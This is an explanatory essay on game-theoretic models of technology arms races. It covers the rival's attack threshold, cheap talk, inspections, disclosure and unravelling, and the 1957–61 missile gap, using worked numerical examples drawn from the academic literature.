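# Verified and Unverified Claims of Progress in Technology Arms Races: Signalling, Inspections and Preventive Attack

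## What does a rival need to know about another state's progress, and why?

A technology arms race is a contest in which states compete to be first to a weapon, or to some other capability, that would change the balance of power between them. One state, the *developer*, works on the new technology and knows roughly how far it has got. Another state, the *rival*, fears the result but does not know how close the developer is. It has to estimate this from satellite pictures, defectors, intercepted messages and the developer's own statements. Inspectors can sometimes enter the buildings, but often they can't, and the rival then has little else to go on.

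A rival's beliefs about a state's progress matter because they can affect whether it attacks. If the rival thinks the work is nearly done, it has a reason to bomb the laboratories before they produce any weapons. If it thinks the work will take years, it can wait, negotiate, or hope that the project fails.

Most of the theory was developed around nuclear weapons, where a system of inspection already exists. Article 3 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires member states without such weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that the usual view, that inspections like these build trust and ambiguity endangers peace, fails in some cases. Whether that view holds depends on what the rival would do with the information.

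### An attack with a closing date

A rival has only until the weapon is complete to stop the work or set it back by attacking. After that, the developer can use the weapon to defend itself or retaliate, and an attack achieves much less. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model two states that bargain while one runs a weapons programme and the other observes its progress imperfectly. They prove in the online appendix that any war in the model must start before the developer has the weapon. Once the developer has it, the rival offers the developer just as much as it could get by fighting, and the developer accepts.

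For simplicity, this section assumes that an attack works only before the weapon is finished. Real programmes have no such clear point of completion. In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) let the rival destroy finished bombs as well as factories, and they count a state as having the bomb when it is within a year or two of one.

An attack of this sort is *preventive*, meaning that it is meant to stop a future shift in power. A *preemptive* attack forestalls an enemy attack that the attacker thinks is imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon. The usual textbook example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian forces had already massed in Sinai. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for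 War*, traces the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their state is losing ground to a rising adversary, and to their fear of what will follow. The strength of the motive depends, among other things, on how fast they expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to end up and how likely they think a later war is. Because these are all expectations, a wrong estimate of the developer's progress can produce the motive as well as a right one. The developer's promise of later restraint does little to weaken the motive, because nothing binds a state not to use power that it will have later (the commitment problem).

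A rival needs to know whether a programme exists and how close it is to completion. Debs and Monteiro (2014) show in *Known Unknowns* that when the decision to invest in a weapon is fully visible, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. If a state can invest undetected, it may be tempted to present the world with a finished weapon, and its adversaries, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence. In Bas and Coe's account, the rival knows that there may be a programme but is unsure when it will produce a weapon. It watches and waits until completion seems imminent. Sometimes it waits too long and the weapon arrives as a surprise, and sometimes it fights a war over progress that the developer has not made.

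### A developer that is near or far

In a simple numerical example, the developer is *near* completion with probability p and otherwise *far* from it. The developer knows which is true, but the rival knows only p and can either attack now or wait. Losses are in arbitrary units.

| | Developer is near | Developer is far |
|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks | Rival loses 4, developer loses 6 | Rival loses 4, developer loses 6 |
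| Rival waits | Rival loses 10 | Rival loses nothing |

The developer can also open its facilities to inspection, which lowers its payoff by 1. This reduction represents exposed secrets, lost prestige, or whatever else makes states dislike inspectors.

If the rival attacks, it loses 4 whether or not there was anything urgent to attack. If it waits, it loses 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 10p. The rival prefers to attack when 10p is greater than 4, so the *attack threshold* is p = 0.4, where it is indifferent between attacking and waiting. For example, the expected loss from waiting is 5 at p = 0.5, so the rival attacks, but only 3 at p = 0.3, so it waits.

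The threshold for attacking depends only on the ratio of the rival's loss from an attack to its loss from a finished weapon. A rival that stood to lose 40 from the weapon instead of 10 would attack on a suspicion of just over 0.1, which is one reason why it is dangerous for a state to be suspected of building a technology that people describe as decisive. If the rival stood to lose 8 by attacking instead of 4, it would need to be more than 80 per cent sure. The example also assumes that attacks succeed. If they work only eight times in ten, an attack prevents an expected loss of 8p instead of 10p, and the threshold rises to 4/8 = 0.5.

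We can use the same numbers to calculate the value of knowing the truth. At p = 0.5, an ignorant rival attacks and loses 4. A fully informed rival would attack only the near developer, losing 4 half the time and 2 on average, so knowledge is worth 2. At p = 0.3, knowledge cuts the expected loss from 3 to 1.2 and is worth 1.8. Its value peaks at 2.4, at the threshold, and shrinks towards nothing as the rival becomes sure either way. At p = 0.95 it is only 0.2, because the rival would attack anyway and would almost always be right.

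Whether a developer wants its rival to know its progress depends on how far along it is. At p = 0.5, the rival attacks a far developer only because it cannot tell that developer from a near one. The far developer loses 6, so it would gladly have the rival know the truth. At p = 0.3, the same uncertainty protects a near developer from attack, and it would lose 6 if the rival learned the truth.

Jelnov and his co-authors derive a threshold of the same kind. They set the rival's payoff at 1 for its best outcome (no bomb, no attack) and 0 for its worst (a bomb, no attack). If w is the rival's payoff from destroying a real bomb and r its payoff from attacking a state without one, it attacks when its belief that there is a bomb exceeds (1 − r)/(1 − r + w). In the near/far example, an attack is a loss of 4 whether or not there is a bomb. On a scale where a loss of 10 is 0 and no loss is 1, w and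 r are therefore both 0.6, and the formula again gives 0.4. Jelnov and colleagues assume that r is smaller than w, meaning that the rival minds a mistaken attack more than a justified one, so the example, where the two are equal, is the limiting case. In their own numerical illustration, r is 0.2 and w is 0.7, and the threshold is higher, at about 0.53, because a mistaken attack is worse for the rival.

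A larger difference is that in their model the developer secretly decides whether to build. In the near/far example, the developer's progress is fixed in advance, as it is in *Intelligence on Weapons*, an unfinished draft by the same three economists, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2016). This suits a question about claims of progress, but it leaves out how the prospect of inspection or attack might change what the developer chooses to build.

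### Types, signals and beliefs

In game theory, a player's *type* is whatever it knows about itself that the other players do not. Here there are two types of developer, near and far. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its Nobel *Award ceremony speech*, credited the economist John Harsanyi with the analysis of games in which players have such private information. He developed it around the time he was working on arms control. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*, he was among a group of game theorists who advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968.

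A *signal* is something the rival can observe that may depend on the developer's type, such as an announcement that the weapon is years away or a refusal to admit inspectors. The literature also uses the word for reports from the rival's own spies, although the developer does not choose to send those.

A *belief* is the probability that a player assigns to each of the other player's possible types, given what it has seen. Before any signal arrives, the rival's belief that the developer is near is p.

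*Bayes' rule* is the formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. Suppose p, the rival's initial belief that the developer is near, is 0.3, and its intelligence service is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the developer is near or far. Out of 100 such developers, 30 are near, and the service correctly reports 24 of them as near. The other 70 are far, and it wrongly reports 14 of them as near. So if the service reports "near", the rival's belief rises from 0.3 to 24/38, or about 0.63. This is above the threshold of 0.4, so a rival that would have waited now attacks, although more than a third of the developers reported as near are actually far. In the notation of the 2016 draft by Jelnov and colleagues, with β for the prior probability of "near" and α for the precision of the intelligence, the revised belief is βα/(βα + (1 − β)(1 − α)).

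A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which every player does the best it can given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. A rival with a belief of 0.3 would not attack in such an equilibrium, because it would lose 4 by attacking and avoid an expected loss of only 3.

Bayes' rule does not apply to events that have zero probability under the players' strategies. Suppose the strategies say that no developer of either type ever invites inspectors, and then an invitation arrives. Applying the rule would mean dividing zero by zero, so the theorist has to choose the rival's belief. The rival's reaction depends on that belief, and may be what keeps developers from inviting inspectors. Baliga and Sjöström require only that all types of the surprised player revise their beliefs in the same way. Because this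 requirement is weak, a model can have several equilibria, some of them resting on rather odd beliefs about events that never happen in equilibrium.

In a *pooling equilibrium* all types send the same signal, so the rival learns nothing from it. If near and far developers both announce that they are years from completion, a rival that put the probability of facing a near developer at 0.5 keeps it at 0.5. In a *separating equilibrium* different types send different signals, so the rival learns the type. If far developers admit inspectors and near ones refuse them, the rival's probability that a developer is near drops to 0 if that developer admits inspectors and rises to 1 if it refuses. Whether developers would behave in either way depends on what they gain and lose by it.

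Information is *hard* if its owner can prove it to others and *soft* if not. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, whether a state possesses advanced weapons is hard information, because inspectors can check. Whether its leader would be willing to give those weapons to terrorists is soft, because inspectors cannot verify it. Information about progress can be either. The number of centrifuges in a hall is hard information if the developer lets someone in to count them, but soft if the developer only states it in a press release.

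### Fear and opportunism

A *fearful* rival, like the one in the near/far example, attacks because the developer is close to a weapon. The rival in the 2017 model by Jelnov and colleagues is also fearful. It wants to attack a state that has the bomb or nearly has it, and would rather leave any other state alone. An *opportunistic* rival, which is central to Baliga and Sjöström's model, attacks because the developer is still unarmed and therefore easy to beat, so it has less reason to attack a state that already has the weapon.

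In the model, an opportunistic rival gains a from any attack, loses a further c if its victim turns out to be armed, and loses d if it leaves an armed state in peace. With the invented values a = 2, c = 5 and an expected d of 1, which satisfy the model's conditions, attacking an unarmed developer brings 2 and waiting brings 0. If the developer is armed, attacking brings 2 − 5 = −3 and waiting brings −1. If x is the rival's belief that the developer is armed, it attacks when 2 − 5x is greater than −x, or when x is below 0.5. Unlike the fearful rival, which attacks when its belief is above a threshold, the opportunist attacks when its belief is below one.

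The model also includes doves, who never attack because they gain nothing from it, and hawks, who gain so much from attacking that they do it regardless of what they find. Information about the developer's arsenal doesn't affect whether either type attacks.

A developer wants to seem far from success to a rival that would attack if it were near, and near to a rival that would attack if it were far. An opportunist cares about whether the developer can already hit back, not how soon it will be able to, so in its case "near" means that the developer can retaliate now and "far" means that it can't.

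| Kind of rival | A far or unarmed developer wants the rival to believe | A near or armed developer wants the rival to believe | Developer that gains if the rival learns the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful | "It is far" | "It is far" | The far one |
| Opportunistic | "It is armed" | "It is armed" | The armed one |

Within each row, both developers want the rival to believe the same thing, which makes it hard for the rival to learn from what they say. The theory of *cheap talk* (statements that require no sacrifice, bind nobody and cannot be checked) starts from this problem. Disclosure theory deals with the last column. It asks when a developer can prove the claim it wants believed, if that claim is true, and what the rival should infer when other developers stay silent. A state with nothing for inspectors to find has an incentive to let them in if its rival is fearful, while a state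 with a weapon has that incentive if its rival is an opportunist.

The table has exceptions. An armed state facing an opportunist may still prefer to keep quiet, because the rival could take a display of its weapons as a sign of a reckless leader and attack anyway. Baliga and Sjöström find that this happens when the rival's fear of weapons in reckless hands is strong enough. Disclosure also has an ordinary military drawback. Bernard Brodie observed in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* that almost any disclosure of a technical advance impresses an adversary but also gives something away, so secrecy and demonstration constantly conflict. Some developers may even want to be attacked. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, consider a state without a bomb that hopes to provoke a strike because it expects to gain support at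 home and abroad. Such a state would like a fearful rival to believe that it is close to having one.

A developer can also face both kinds of rival at once. The 2008 and 2017 models both use the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example, although one centres on an opportunistic rival and the other on a fearful one. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account in which Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt abroad because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. Jelnov and colleagues identify those enemies as Iran and Israel. The United States, however, justified its invasion largely by the weapons he was supposed to have. Saddam needed to convince the United States that he was unarmed while keeping Iran convinced that he was armed, and any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the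 United States would also have revealed the truth to Iran.

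## Why are statements that cannot be checked ignored?

In the near/far example, the developer can now make a statement before the rival decides. It can say that the weapon is years away, that the work is almost done, or anything else. The statement is cheap talk, so it does not change the losses or the attack threshold of 0.4.

Suppose both types told the truth and the rival believed them. The rival would attack any developer that said "almost done" and leave alone any that said "years away". A near developer would then lose 6 by being honest and nothing by lying, so it would say "years away" too. Both types therefore make the same statement in equilibrium, and the rival keeps its prior belief. It attacks every developer at p = 0.5 and none at p = 0.3, as it would if they had said nothing.

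Partial honesty doesn't help. If there are 100 developers at p = 0.5 and half of the 50 near ones confess, the other 25 say "years away" along with the 50 far ones. A rival that hears "years away" now puts the chance of "near" at 25/75, or one third, and waits. But the 25 that confess get bombed, and each could have avoided it by saying what the others said. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), lecture notes for a graduate course at MIT, gives the general rule that if what the speaker wants does not depend on the truth, the speaker must be indifferent among all the messages it ever sends. In the example, every statement in use must therefore carry the same risk of attack. The rival's beliefs after the various statements must also average to its prior. At p = 0.5, at least one statement must leave its belief at 0.5 or higher and bring a certain attack, so every statement brings a certain attack.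 At p = 0.3, at least one must leave its belief at 0.3 or lower and bring no attack, so no statement brings an attack.

At p = 0.5, both the far developer and the rival would do better if the rival knew the truth. The near developer gains nothing by lying, because the rival attacks it anyway. But the rival still ignores statements it cannot check, because the near developer would lie if the rival were ready to believe it.

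Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which statements are unrelated to the truth and the listener ignores them. If the rival ignores what developers say, the developers have no reason to make their statements depend on the facts, and if the statements don't depend on the facts, the rival is right to ignore them. So even where talk could convey information, it may not.

### When the two sides want nearly the same thing

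Talk can inform if different types want the listener to believe different things. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when speaker and listener agree in part. They found that the speaker divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

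For example, suppose a developer has between 0 and 10 years of work left, with every figure equally likely. The rival is deciding how many years to allow for building its own defences, not whether to attack. It wants to allow exactly as long as the developer will take, but the developer wants it to allow one year more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the number of years the rival allows and the number that side prefers.

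The developer cannot credibly say "four years", because a developer with three years left would say the same. It can credibly say "less than three years" or "more than three years", and the rival then plans for the middle of the interval, which is 1.5 or 6.5 years. A developer with exactly three years left wants the rival to plan for four. Both plans are 2.5 years away from that, so it has no preference between the two statements. A developer with two years left wants the rival to plan for three, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so it truthfully says "less than three years".

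The rival learns less from the developer's statements as the two sides' interests diverge. If the developer wants b extra years, the dividing line is at 5 − 2b. It reaches zero at b = 2.5, and beyond that the rival learns nothing from any statement.

In the near/far example, the developer and the rival disagree completely about the rival's only decision, which is whether to attack. Both the near and the far developer want no attack at all, so neither wants one that is slightly earlier or smaller.

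Statements that cannot be checked can still be credible when the speaker knows about more than one thing. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller with two goods wants only to make a sale. The seller can credibly say which good is better, because either answer serves it equally well, and the buyer then buys with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, since even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could decide what the seller says. A developer asked how close it is to a weapon is in a worse position than the seller, because one of the two answers leads to it being bombed.

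### Talk about intentions

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that talk can succeed in arms negotiations, where it might be expected to fail because every state would like the others to disarm. In the paper's game, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that stays unarmed while the other builds loses d. A state that builds pays a cost c, and gains μ if the other does not build. Each state knows its own cost but not the other's, so c is its type.

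Suppose, using invented numbers, that d is 10, μ is 0.4, and the cost c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. One state in 20 has a cost below 0.4 and builds whatever the other state does. The remaining 19 would most like nobody to build, but they would all rather build than be the only one without weapons.

Even such rare aggressors make an arms race certain, although all types would prefer that neither side built. A state that expects its opponent to build with probability q prefers to build if its own cost is below (1 − q)μ + qd. At q = 0.05 this threshold is 0.88, so 11 per cent of states build. Knowing that, states with costs up to about 1.46 build as well, which raises the share to 18 per cent. The share then rises to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent.

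Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier effect. The process reaches every state if F(c)d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of states with a cost of c or less. If low-cost states are rare enough, this condition fails and the process can stop partway.

Now let both states announce "Dove" or "Hawk" before they decide. The obvious arrangement, in which tough states say Hawk and peaceful ones say Dove, does not work. Saying Hawk would put the opponent on its guard, so the toughest states would rather say Dove, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race would still be certain. The arrangement that does work has three groups:

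- *Very tough* states have the lowest costs. They say Dove, because that gives them the best chance of an unarmed opponent, and then they build.
- *Fairly tough* states have slightly higher costs. They say Hawk.
- *Normal* states are all the rest. They say Dove and mean it.

If both states say Hawk, neither builds. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build. If both say Dove, normal states do not build and very tough ones do.

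The fairly tough states identify themselves because they care most about matching their opponent's choice. Saying Hawk gets them into more arms races, but they always know what the opponent will do. If they said Dove, they would have to gamble on the other side's sincerity, as normal states do, and building costs them too little to make that gamble worthwhile. Their honesty also stops the multiplier, in which fear of the very tough states spreads through the fairly tough ones to everyone else. When both sides say Dove, each knows that the other is not fairly tough, so fear cannot spread this way.

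Solving their equations for the invented numbers gives the results below. Without messages, both sides would build with certainty in both rows.

| Gain from being the only one to build (μ) | States that build regardless | Neither builds | Only one builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 20 | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 800 | 85% | 11% | 4% |

As μ shrinks towards zero, so does the probability of an arms race. The middle outcome, in which a very tough state takes advantage of a normal one, remains possible. Baliga and Sjöström show that any cheap-talk equilibrium that rules it out makes an arms race certain again. Their historical example is the naval accord of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to keep the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one but did not intend to keep his word.

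These results do not help the far developer. In the arms-race game, states differ in how much they want to match the other side's choice, so different types are willing to say different things. The near and far developers have no such choice to match. Both are waiting to find out whether the rival will bomb them, and they have the same preferences about that, so they have reason to say the same things. Baliga and Sjöström say that their results do not apply to decisions about starting a war if the perceived advantage of striking first is large. A rival that fears a finished weapon is close to that case, because it would strike a near developer no matter how peaceful it believed that developer's current plans to be.

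Statements about intentions can also matter in a crisis. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models bargaining in which a threatened state can do more than stand firm or back down. An adversary's statements can then change what that state believes about the adversary's intentions, even if they carry no direct penalty for the adversary. Again, these statements concern what a state wants, not its technological progress.

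### When neither side is sure what the technology does

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, object that talk may fail even between two states with peaceful intentions. In the 2004 model, each state is unsure of the other's private costs. In theirs, both are unsure whether current military technology favours the attacker, which affects them equally. If it does, each state's best choice is to act aggressively, whatever the other does. If it favours the defender, each prefers to cooperate if the other does. Each state has its own slightly inaccurate information about which is true.

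Suppose that in the second case a state facing a defector gets 3 by defecting and nothing by cooperating, while a state facing a cooperator gets 1 less by defecting than by cooperating. To cooperate, a state then needs to be at least 75 per cent sure that the other will. A state with a low enough reading knows that the attacker is favoured, and defects. If any states cooperate, there must be a lowest reading at which they do. But a state with that reading thinks the other's is as likely as not to be lower, in which case the other defects. It is at most 50 per cent sure that the other will cooperate, so it defects too. There can therefore be no such reading, and no state ever cooperates. This holds even when both states are certain that the defender is favoured and that the other knows it, because doubt remains at some further level of what each knows about the other's knowledge.

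Acharya and Ramsay then let the states exchange messages. In one version of the game, no exchange leads to cooperation. In two others, talk fails if only one state can speak and has a finite number of messages. It also fails if both can speak but each has only two messages and would give up little by defecting against a cooperator. Unlike the private costs in the 2004 model, shared uncertainty about technology does not give different types of state different reasons to tell the truth.

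They acknowledge that their results don't contradict the earlier ones or cover every possible form of talk, and that cooperation can return if defecting is risky enough. They also suspect that costly signals would often work where words fail. In a race for a new weapon, though, much of the uncertainty is about what the weapon will do for whoever gets it first. This is the kind of shared uncertainty they describe, so the 2004 result is probably too optimistic for such a race, even where the talk is only about intentions.

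### Threats in the laboratory

People sometimes respond to cheap talk that, in theory, they should ignore. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011), students played a game in which a *defender* faced eight *entrants* in turn. Each entrant decided whether to challenge, and the defender decided whether to fight those who did. One defender in three was strong and preferred to fight. The rest were weak and earned 160 by giving way but only 70 by fighting. Entrants did not know which type they faced, but they could see how the defender had treated earlier entrants.

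The students played the whole sequence five times without messages. Then the experimenters let each defender tell each entrant privately whether it would fight. Nobody else saw the message, so bluffing could not hurt a defender's reputation for honesty. All defenders want to keep entrants out, just as both types of developer want to avoid an attack. The theory therefore predicts that every defender will threaten to fight and that entrants will ignore the threats.

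Defenders threatened to fight in 91 per cent of cases, yet entrants still took the threats seriously. Without messages, 83 per cent of first entrants challenged the defender, compared with only 38 per cent after a threat. Among second entrants whose defender had not yet faced a challenge, the rate fell from 100 to 52 per cent. After that, the effect disappeared as long as the defender had not backed down, and in later rounds threats were associated with slightly more challenges. By then, entrants could judge defenders by their past actions. Weak defenders were also about 16 percentage points more likely to fight the first entrant after threatening to, although this result is of borderline statistical significance.

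Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat may have shown that the defender understood the game, or that some people dislike going back on their word. The comparison of entry rates rests on only 16 entrants, all of whom played first without messages, so some of the change could come from experience. Tingley and Walter think this unlikely, because behaviour changed little over the five rounds without messages. Earlier experiments on bargaining with conflicting interests had found that talk had little effect or only a temporary one. But *Credible Threats* (2025), a draft paper on a bargaining experiment, reports that threats changed what people believed, made costly punishment more common and deterred the other players.

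The result for first entrants is perhaps the most relevant to preventive attack, because a rival usually decides whether to attack only once. But a government that has watched a weapons programme for years knows much more than a student who meets a stranger through a computer. The students' messages were also promises about what they would do next, which a defender can keep by fighting. A developer that says it is far from finishing is describing its current progress, and if it is in fact near, saying so doesn't make the claim true.

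### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, the Soviet Union made claims about its missiles that the United States could not at first check. In August 1957 it announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach America from Soviet territory. This was true, and in October the same type of rocket launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The Soviet Union then began to claim a large missile force. In January 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a Communist Party congress that serial production of intercontinental missiles was under way. In November he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

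The Soviet Union had an incentive to overstate its missile strength. The United States had far more bombers and nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders wanted it to think that an attack, or firm resistance over Berlin, would bring a devastating reply. A weak state has reason to exaggerate its strength to an opportunistic rival, and the logic of the near/far example applies in reverse. The Soviet Union would have boasted about its missiles whether it had hundreds or hardly any, so Washington should have learned nothing from the boast.

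American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were high. A National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 forecast that the first Soviet intercontinental missile would enter service in 1959, and that the Soviet Union could have 100 about a year later and 500 by 1962 at the latest. The estimate of February 1960 lowered the forecast to between 140 and 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Politicians and journalists spoke of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

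American U-2 spy planes had not found such a force, but they had left much of the Soviet Union unphotographed. In August 1960, the first successful Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, after further satellite missions, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers and expected no marked increase in the following months. Later accounts generally put the number of operational launchers at about four.

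Washington had reasons besides Khrushchev's boasts to believe that the Soviet Union had many missiles. The test flights and Sputnik proved that Soviet engineers could build such a missile, but did not show how many they had built. Analysts estimated the number mainly from what Soviet industry could produce if it tried, and Khrushchev's figures were consistent with their estimates. The agencies also had their own interests. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, tended to give the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy the lowest. In terms of the model, the rival's prior was already high for other reasons, and it is hard to say how much the boasts raised it.

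The model also allows the rival only to attack or wait, but the United States could also build more missiles itself. Soviet boasts meant to discourage an opportunist also alarmed a fearful rival, and they helped make the political case for this buildup. By the mid-1960s the United States had about a thousand intercontinental missiles.

Khrushchev's boasts were no longer useful once the Americans could count launchers from orbit. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said in a speech that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. The Americans now knew that Khrushchev was behind and had said so publicly. Many historians think this was one of his reasons for sending shorter-range missiles, which he had in quantity, to Cuba the following year.

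## How does inspection let a state prove that it is not close?

A developer can say that its weapon is years away even when it is close, so the statement alone is not proof. Inspectors will confirm the claim only if it is true, so a developer that is years away can prove this by letting them in.

Suppose that in the near/far example the developer can admit or refuse inspectors before the rival decides whether to attack. Inspectors always discover the truth and report it to the rival. As before, an attack lowers the developer's payoff by 6, inspection lowers it by 1, and the rival attacks if it puts the probability of "near" above 0.4.

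A near developer always refuses inspection. If it admitted inspectors, the rival would learn that it was near and attack, and the developer would lose 7. It loses at most 6 by refusing. A far developer that admits inspectors loses 1 and is then safe from attack. If it refuses, its expected loss is 6 times the probability that the rival attacks after a refusal, so it prefers inspection when that probability is above 1/6.

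### A rival that would otherwise attack

At p = 0.5, a far developer always does better by accepting inspection than by refusing it. Without inspections, the rival attacks every developer. If all far developers refuse inspection, the rival learns nothing from a refusal and still attacks everyone, so each far developer loses 6 when it could have lost 1 by accepting. If only some far developers refuse, near ones make up more than half of those that refuse, which gives the rival even more reason to attack.

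The only equilibrium is a separating one, in which far developers admit inspectors, near developers refuse, and the rival attacks those that refuse. The probability of an attack falls from 1 to 0.5. The far developer's loss falls from 6 to 1, and the rival's expected loss falls from 4 to 2. The near developer loses 6 either way, so nobody is worse off.

### A rival that would otherwise wait

At p = 0.3, the rival attacks nobody if there are no inspections. Once inspectors are available, there are three equilibria:

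- *Everyone refuses.* A refusal tells the rival nothing, so it keeps its belief of 0.3 and waits. A far developer has no reason to pay 1 for safety that it already has.
- *Far developers open and near ones refuse.* The rival attacks any developer that refuses, because only near ones do. A far developer opens to avoid that attack.
- *Some far developers open and others refuse.* Out of 100 developers, all 30 near ones refuse, along with 45 of the 70 far ones (about 64 per cent). Near developers are then 30 of the 75 that refuse, or exactly 40 per cent, and the rival is indifferent between attacking and waiting. It attacks one refusing developer in six, which makes far developers indifferent too.

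| Probability of "near" | Inspections | Attack if near | Attack if far | Overall probability of attack | Rival's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | Voluntary | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | Voluntary, everyone refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | Voluntary, some far developers open | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 3 |
| 0.3 | Voluntary, all far developers open | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
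| 0.3 | Compulsory | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The equilibrium in which only some far developers open to inspection is fragile. If a few more of them opened, near developers would make up more than 40 per cent of those that refuse. The rival would then attack every developer that refused, so the remaining far developers would open too. If a few more far developers refused instead, the rival would stop attacking and nobody would open.

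Which of the other two equilibria occurs depends on what the players expect. Both types of developer prefer the one in which everyone refuses, because they lose nothing. The rival prefers the one in which far developers open, because its expected loss is 1.2 instead of 3. It can bring this about by convincing far developers that it will attack any state that refuses. Once they open, only near developers refuse, so the rival wants to carry out its threat. A treaty under which most states accept inspectors might have a similar effect, since a refusal would then be unusual.

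At p = 0.3, compulsory inspection raises the probability of an attack from 0 to 0.3, because the rival finds out which developers are near and attacks them. Whenever far developers are inspected, whether or not they have a choice, the probability of an attack becomes p. This is lower than before if the rival would have attacked everyone, and higher if it would have attacked nobody. For example, inspection cuts the probability from 1 to 0.41 at p = 0.41, but can raise it from 0 to 0.39 at p = 0.39.

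Inspection therefore shifts attacks towards near developers and does not necessarily reduce the number of attacks. It always protects a far developer that the rival would otherwise have attacked by mistake, but it can also expose a near developer that an uncertain rival would have spared.

### Several stages of progress

With more than two types, disclosure can spread from one type to the next. Suppose a programme has five equally likely stages, and the developer can prove its stage at no cost. The probability of an attack is 20 per cent if the rival thinks the developer is at stage 1, and it rises by 20 points with each stage, reaching 100 per cent at stage 5. If the rival does not know the stage, the probability of an attack is the average of the probabilities for the stages it considers possible.

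If nobody discloses, the rival treats every developer as if it were at the average stage, 3, and attacks with a probability of 60 per cent. Developers at stages 1 and 2 can make an attack less likely by proving how little progress they have made, so they disclose. Only developers at stages 3, 4 and 5 are now silent. Their average is 4, so developers at stage 3 disclose as well. That leaves stages 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5, so developers at stage 4 disclose too. The rival can now be sure that a silent developer is at stage 5. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

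The standard statement of the result is in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman, who published his own version the same year, with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman knows several facts about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer orders. He can be as vague as he likes but cannot make a false statement. Milgrom proves that in every equilibrium of the kind he considers, the buyer ends up knowing everything that matters to the purchase. The buyer assumes that any fact the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

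The proof also works for the five stages. A developer can always prove its stage, so in equilibrium the rival never overestimates the developer's progress. The rival's estimates must also be right on average, so it cannot underestimate any developer's progress either, and every estimate is correct.

Milgrom's model also has an outcome like a babbling equilibrium, in which the buyer decides to ignore the salesman's reports. Milgrom rules it out because a buyer who has just seen precise proof of quality has no reason to ignore it. Similarly, a rival whose inspectors have just found a hall empty has no reason to ignore what they found.

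### What stops unravelling

In the five-stage example, any reduction in the rival's suspicion makes the developer safer, but in the near/far example it often does not. At p = 0.3, the rival's suspicion is already below its threshold for attack, so a far developer gains nothing by reducing that suspicion further. Everyone can therefore refuse inspection in equilibrium without the refusal counting against them. Unravelling occurs only if small changes in the rival's beliefs affect its behaviour.

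The process also stops early if disclosure itself harms the developer. Suppose that in the five-stage example the developer loses 1 from an inspection and 6 from an attack. Developers at stages 1, 2 and 3 still disclose. A developer at stage 4 would lose 5.8 on average by disclosing, 1 from the inspection and 4.8 from the 80 per cent risk of attack. If it stays silent, as a developer at stage 5 does, the risk is 90 per cent and it loses 5.4 on average. It therefore stays silent, and the rival cannot tell it from a developer that is about to finish.

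One disadvantage of disclosure may be that it helps a competitor. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms racing through two stages of research, the first of which may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can earn a reward by publishing its solution, but this lets the other firm start on the second stage too. In equilibrium, a firm publishes if it succeeds early. If it succeeds later, it keeps the solution secret, hoping the other firm will soon give up. During that later period, a firm cannot conclude from its rival's silence that the rival has not solved the first stage.

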